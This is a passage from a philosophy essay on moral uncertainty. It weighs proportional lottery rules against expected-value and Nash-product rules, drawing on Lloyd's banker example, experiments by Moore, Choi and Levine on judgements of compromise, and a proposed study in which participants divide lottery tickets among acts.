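Probability matching, the habit of guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs, might seem to give the proportional rule some support. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* cites 1991 work by the economist Graham Loomes in which many people did something similar with money, dividing their resources among options in proportion to the options' chances.

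Lloyd regards this as a bias or a rule of thumb, and compares it to how some people invest their savings. Investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse often put four fifths into shares. They are dividing their money evenly among the available funds, which is hard to justify as a response to risk. The proportional rule has the same weakness when a menu contains several versions of one act.

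Yet Lloyd defends proportional division when the uncertainty is moral. In his example, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Dividing her donations in the same proportions seems reasonable to him. If each theory counts a dollar for its own cause as worth five for the other, maximising expected value would mean giving everything to global health. Lloyd reports that his intuition for the split survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about ordinary risk, and argues that a response can be irrational under one kind of uncertainty and rational under the other.

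A gradualist can use that argument to resist the dice-bet objection. But the argument only removes a reason to distrust proportionality. Lloyd's positive evidence for proportionality is his own reaction to a case about dividing money. A split donation, unlike a draw, benefits both causes. Lloyd stipulates that neither theory is risk-seeking, so each ranks a certain donation at least as high as a lottery with the same expected donation. The split is therefore at least as good as the draw on both theories, and anyone who dislikes risk will prefer it.

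The difference matters even more for small shares. Suppose the banker also has a little sympathy for a third cause that she thinks is mostly misguided. She might happily send it 5 per cent of her money but refuse to take a 5 per cent risk of sending it everything. So the fact that people give small shares to weak claims does not show that they would give a weak act a small chance of being chosen. Lloyd also notes that philosophers disagree about lotteries. One version of a bargaining theory developed by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt permits the banker to use any lottery that gives global health 60 per cent of the money on average, provided that both theories are risk-neutral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this implausible, but Lloyd is not sure that he does.

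### Which compromises people prefer

Lloyd thinks that many people would choose an option for certain when it is nearly as good as the best on every view. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested how people make similar trade-offs between groups. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit. One saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

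The first of these proposals has the larger sum, 203 dollars against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Economists call the rule that picks the largest product the Nash product, and it penalises any proposal that leaves some group with almost nothing. To avoid relying on a few cases picked to support a theory, Moore and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios by computer. They tested a sample in which picking the largest sum and picking the largest product led to different choices.

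Participants who saw only numbers chose the proposal with the larger product in 116 of 216 answers, and the one with the larger sum in 37. With charts, they chose the larger product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, even when the only chart showed each proposal's total benefit as an area, which should have favored the sum. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality wherever the two rules disagreed.

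The result suggests that people would favour B in Peterson's example of Alice and Bob, since 50 times 49 is much larger than 99 times 1. The proportional rule picks B only about half the time. But Moore and colleagues asked for a compromise, a word that may lead people towards equal shares, and they asked about the interests of groups. They say that the same mathematics applies when one person weighs conflicting values, though the assumptions behind it may not.

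Participants also handled lists of numbers badly. In some scenarios one proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, and participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, or 42 per cent, when guessing would have given 33 per cent. With charts, the figure was 64 to 76 per cent. An agent who has to compare several ratings in her head might do no better than the participants without charts, and would then perform poor acts by mistake wherever she set her cut.

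The percentages are also not evidence that anybody wants a lottery. In the disagreements without charts, about 54 per cent of the answers went to one proposal, 17 per cent to another and 29 per cent to the third. Each answer was somebody's choice of a single proposal, so the spread could come entirely from differences between people and from confusion, even though it looks like the output of a random choice rule.

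People's preferences among fixed proposals don't predict which ones they would keep in a lottery. Suppose X gives two groups benefits of 101 and 1, Y gives them 1 and 101, and Z gives them 20 each. If people have to pick one proposal, the product of the two groups' benefits is highest for Z, at 400 against 101 for X or Y. If they may toss a coin between X and Y, each group expects 51, and the product of those expectations is 2,601. Giving Z any chance would lower both groups' expectations, so someone who applies the product to expected benefits will leave Z out of the lottery, while someone who applies it to what the groups receive after the toss will still prefer Z. Only a study that offered people the lottery could tell these two attitudes apart.

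### Asking about the lottery itself

A study of where people cut would need each participant to rate the acts on a menu and then divide lottery tickets among them. If a participant rated an act above zero but gave it no tickets, that would reveal a cut. Without the ratings, the researcher could not tell whether the participant had excluded a slightly right act or thought it entirely wrong. The study would need many tickets, because a participant with only a hundred could not give an act a half per cent chance.

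Watching people choose would be much less informative than having them assign tickets. If somebody gives E a 5 per cent chance, a researcher would need to watch fifty-nine choices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing her perform it at least once. With tickets, researchers could also change the menu of acts. If participants give D tickets only after A becomes unavailable, their cut is relative to the other acts on the menu. If they withdraw tickets when the harm from an act increases but its rating stays the same, they are using something besides the rating to assign tickets.

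Such a study would describe people's habits, and a common habit can be a mistake, as the example of the investors and their lists of funds shows. But philosophers treat their own considered reactions to cases as evidence about what to do, and they have no obvious reason to ignore other people's. The evidence would be better if participants understood what they were choosing. A researcher could show them how small chances add up over repeated choices and how much the lottery lowers average rightness, and then let them move their tickets.
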